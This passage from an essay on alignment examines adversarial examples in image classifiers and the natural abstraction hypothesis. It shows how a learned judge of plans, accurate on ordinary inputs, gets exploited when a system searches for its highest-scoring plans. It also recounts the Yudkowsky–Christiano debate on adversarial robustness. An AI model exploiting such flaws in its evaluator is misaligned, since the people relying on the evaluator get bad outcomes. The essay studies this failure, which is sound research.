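On Wentworth's view, the vulnerability of image classifiers is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Sorting still pictures into ten classes rewards very little general ability, so on his account a classifier may use only some natural abstractions, or get some things wrong. But the hypothesis then predicts little about classifiers, and anyone who discounts their failures must also discount their successes as evidence for it. Testing the hypothesis would require capable general systems.

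In the same interview, Wentworth argues for the hypothesis by pointing out that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to divide one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, so babies must already expect some divisions rather than others. That seems right, but it shows only that learners need such expectations, which human brains could have evolved without neural networks sharing them. The argument supports the hypothesis only if other kinds of learner would acquire the same expectations from the world.

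### A budget drawn for human eyes

The definition of an adversarial example depends on human judgment. Davis points out that no program can check whether an input is adversarial. A program can search for pictures that raise a network's loss, but people decide which of these still look normal. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a robust network on handwritten digits, and attacks on it didn't succeed often until the changes reached a length of about 4. Many changes of that size were meaningful to people, such as removing part of a 9 to leave a 4 or a 7. When a reader asked how large a change an attacker should be allowed to make, another suggested setting the limit just below the point where the pictures begin to fool people.

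A different observer would set a different limit on how much an attacker may change a picture. In the pixel model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.08, which is small compared with the noise in any one pixel. But to an observer who averages 10,000 pixels, the shift is eight standard deviations, the distance between typical pictures of the two classes. That observer could fairly object that this is a different picture. So anyone who argues that having a concept means ignoring imperceptible differences needs to specify whose perception counts, and the standard argument relies on ours.

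Adversarial vulnerability is still meaningful, because the hypothesis concerns human concepts and people are the right standard for those. But robust accuracy measures only how much a model and people disagree, and doesn't show which of them is closer to the structure of the world.

There may be a reason to favour the features people use that doesn't depend on human eyes. Freiesleben suggests that people ignore the typical texture of a sweater because other features predict better and are easier to recognise from further away. As an object recedes, it fills fewer pixels, so fine patterns blur together while the outline remains. Wentworth's natural abstractions are likewise the information that survives over a distance. Any creature that had to recognise things from near and far would have reason to prefer the outline. But this argument applies only to fine patterns, and an attacker can also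 use a faint shift of every pixel in the same direction, which survives any amount of blurring.

### Searching for the highest score

Alignment researchers care about this because they may want an AI system to act on a learned concept, such as "good conduct". Davis warns that such a concept could classify almost every ordinary action correctly and still be unsafe as the target of a large search. The search will look for the actions that score highest, and those may be strange actions wrongly scored as good.

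To take an invented case, suppose a learned judge of plans is accurate except for one plan in a million, which is terrible but gets a higher score than any good plan. Someone who asks the judge about a single plan will almost never see a problem. If a system instead draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance that it carries out a terrible one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

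| Plans searched | Chance of choosing a terrible one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. A search that follows gradients could be much worse, because it moves directly toward high scores instead of finding them by chance. It also has no limit on how far it can move from familiar plans.

Davis recounts a 2018 disagreement about this between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected any function learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary by the standards of the training data but that the function gets wrong. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them, and he didn't think more computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a larger network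 than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano, mainly because attacks designed on robust networks can also change what people see. That result is encouraging, but attacks still often fool even the best network on RobustBench. Christiano can always reply that networks need more capacity and data, so the results so far fit Yudkowsky's prediction without refuting Christiano's.

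### Objections to the optimistic view

One commenter doubts that adversarial training could be extended from pictures to actions. The trainer has to specify which changes an attacker may make, but a superintelligent planner could do anything. The trainer also has to know the right answer for every altered case. A slightly changed picture of a cat can be assumed to still show a cat, but a slightly changed plan may be a disaster. Asking people to judge each plan would be slow, and adversarial inputs may fool people too. This is probably the most serious objection in the discussion, because it would apply even if image classifiers became perfectly robust.

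Others reply that networks become more human-like as they grow. They cite a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that chose by shape 87 per cent of the time when shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96 per cent for people. The first commenter suspected that deliberate changes in design and training explain part of this result. Even defenders of the argument accept that larger networks still have adversarial examples, though these look less odd to people.

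Davis also finds it hopeful that image generators include nostrils when they draw faces, although nobody lists the parts of a face for them. Early writers on alignment had worried that leaving out a single human value could ruin everything. A commenter objects that a generator only has to produce typical examples, where nobody expects strange failures. The danger returns when someone asks for an outcome that is both excellent and extremely rare. If one in $10^{100}$ random sequences of button presses beats the first boss in a video game, a million training samples will almost certainly contain none, and the system will have learned nothing about what comes after the boss.

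Another objection is that some categories may have no smooth boundary to learn. A tiny change to a business plan can sometimes completely change its outcome, so perhaps no classifier of profitable plans could be robust. One reply was that the true function from plans to profits exists, but standard learning methods approximate it badly. If the objection is right, however, the hypothesis has a different problem, because a category with such an intricate boundary has no simple summary. "Profitable plan" then wouldn't be a natural abstraction, and "good conduct" might not be one either.

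### Having a concept and acting on it

Wentworth doesn't seem to have discussed adversarial examples at any length, but his remarks about robustness are relevant to them. He says in the AXRP interview that good performance alone doesn't lead a system to natural abstractions, because a system could perform perfectly while scrambling all its information on the way in and unscrambling it on the way out. He expects natural abstractions where selection also favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the system's parameters or its data.

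On this reading, adversarial vulnerability is a sign that ordinary training didn't select strongly for the right kind of robustness, and adversarially trained networks should have more natural concepts. This fits the finding that these networks are more similar to one another and to human perception. But this reading also makes convergence depend on how people train a system, while the hypothesis was supposed to cover a wide range of minds.

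Wentworth also allows that some human concepts may not match natural boundaries. He treats words as names for clusters of similar things, so a whale can sit at the edge of both "fish" and "mammal" without undermining either concept. This doesn't explain why models misclassify attacked pictures, because an attacked picture of a cat looks as typical to a person as the original did.

His plan to point an AI system at a human concept requires more than finding the concept inside the system. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept *and* removing or altering it changes how the network uses the concept. A unit can respond to airplanes but have little to do with the network's decision. In one well-known study, researchers matched as many as 37 units of a network to "airplane", counting a unit as a match if its activity overlapped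 the labelled part of the picture by as little as 4 per cent. In follow-up work, removing units that seemed to stand for a concept lowered accuracy on the related class by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case.

A stricter requirement is that a concept keeps guiding what the network does when something searches for high scores. Removing units shows what drives the network's answers on ordinary pictures, but a concept could pass that test and still lose control under search. Adversarial attacks test this directly, so they are much better evidence about what would steer a system under search than about what it represents internally. The chess network represented the right answer without acting on it, since its middle layers found winning moves that its later layers discarded.

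Robust accuracy isn't quite the right measure for this purpose, because it covers only small changes to ordinary pictures. Salvatore and colleagues' unlimited search from noise came closer to the right one. It found that an image an ordinary network confidently labeled "cat" was static, so a system that used this network to make cats would make static instead. For most classes, even the most robust networks would do little better.
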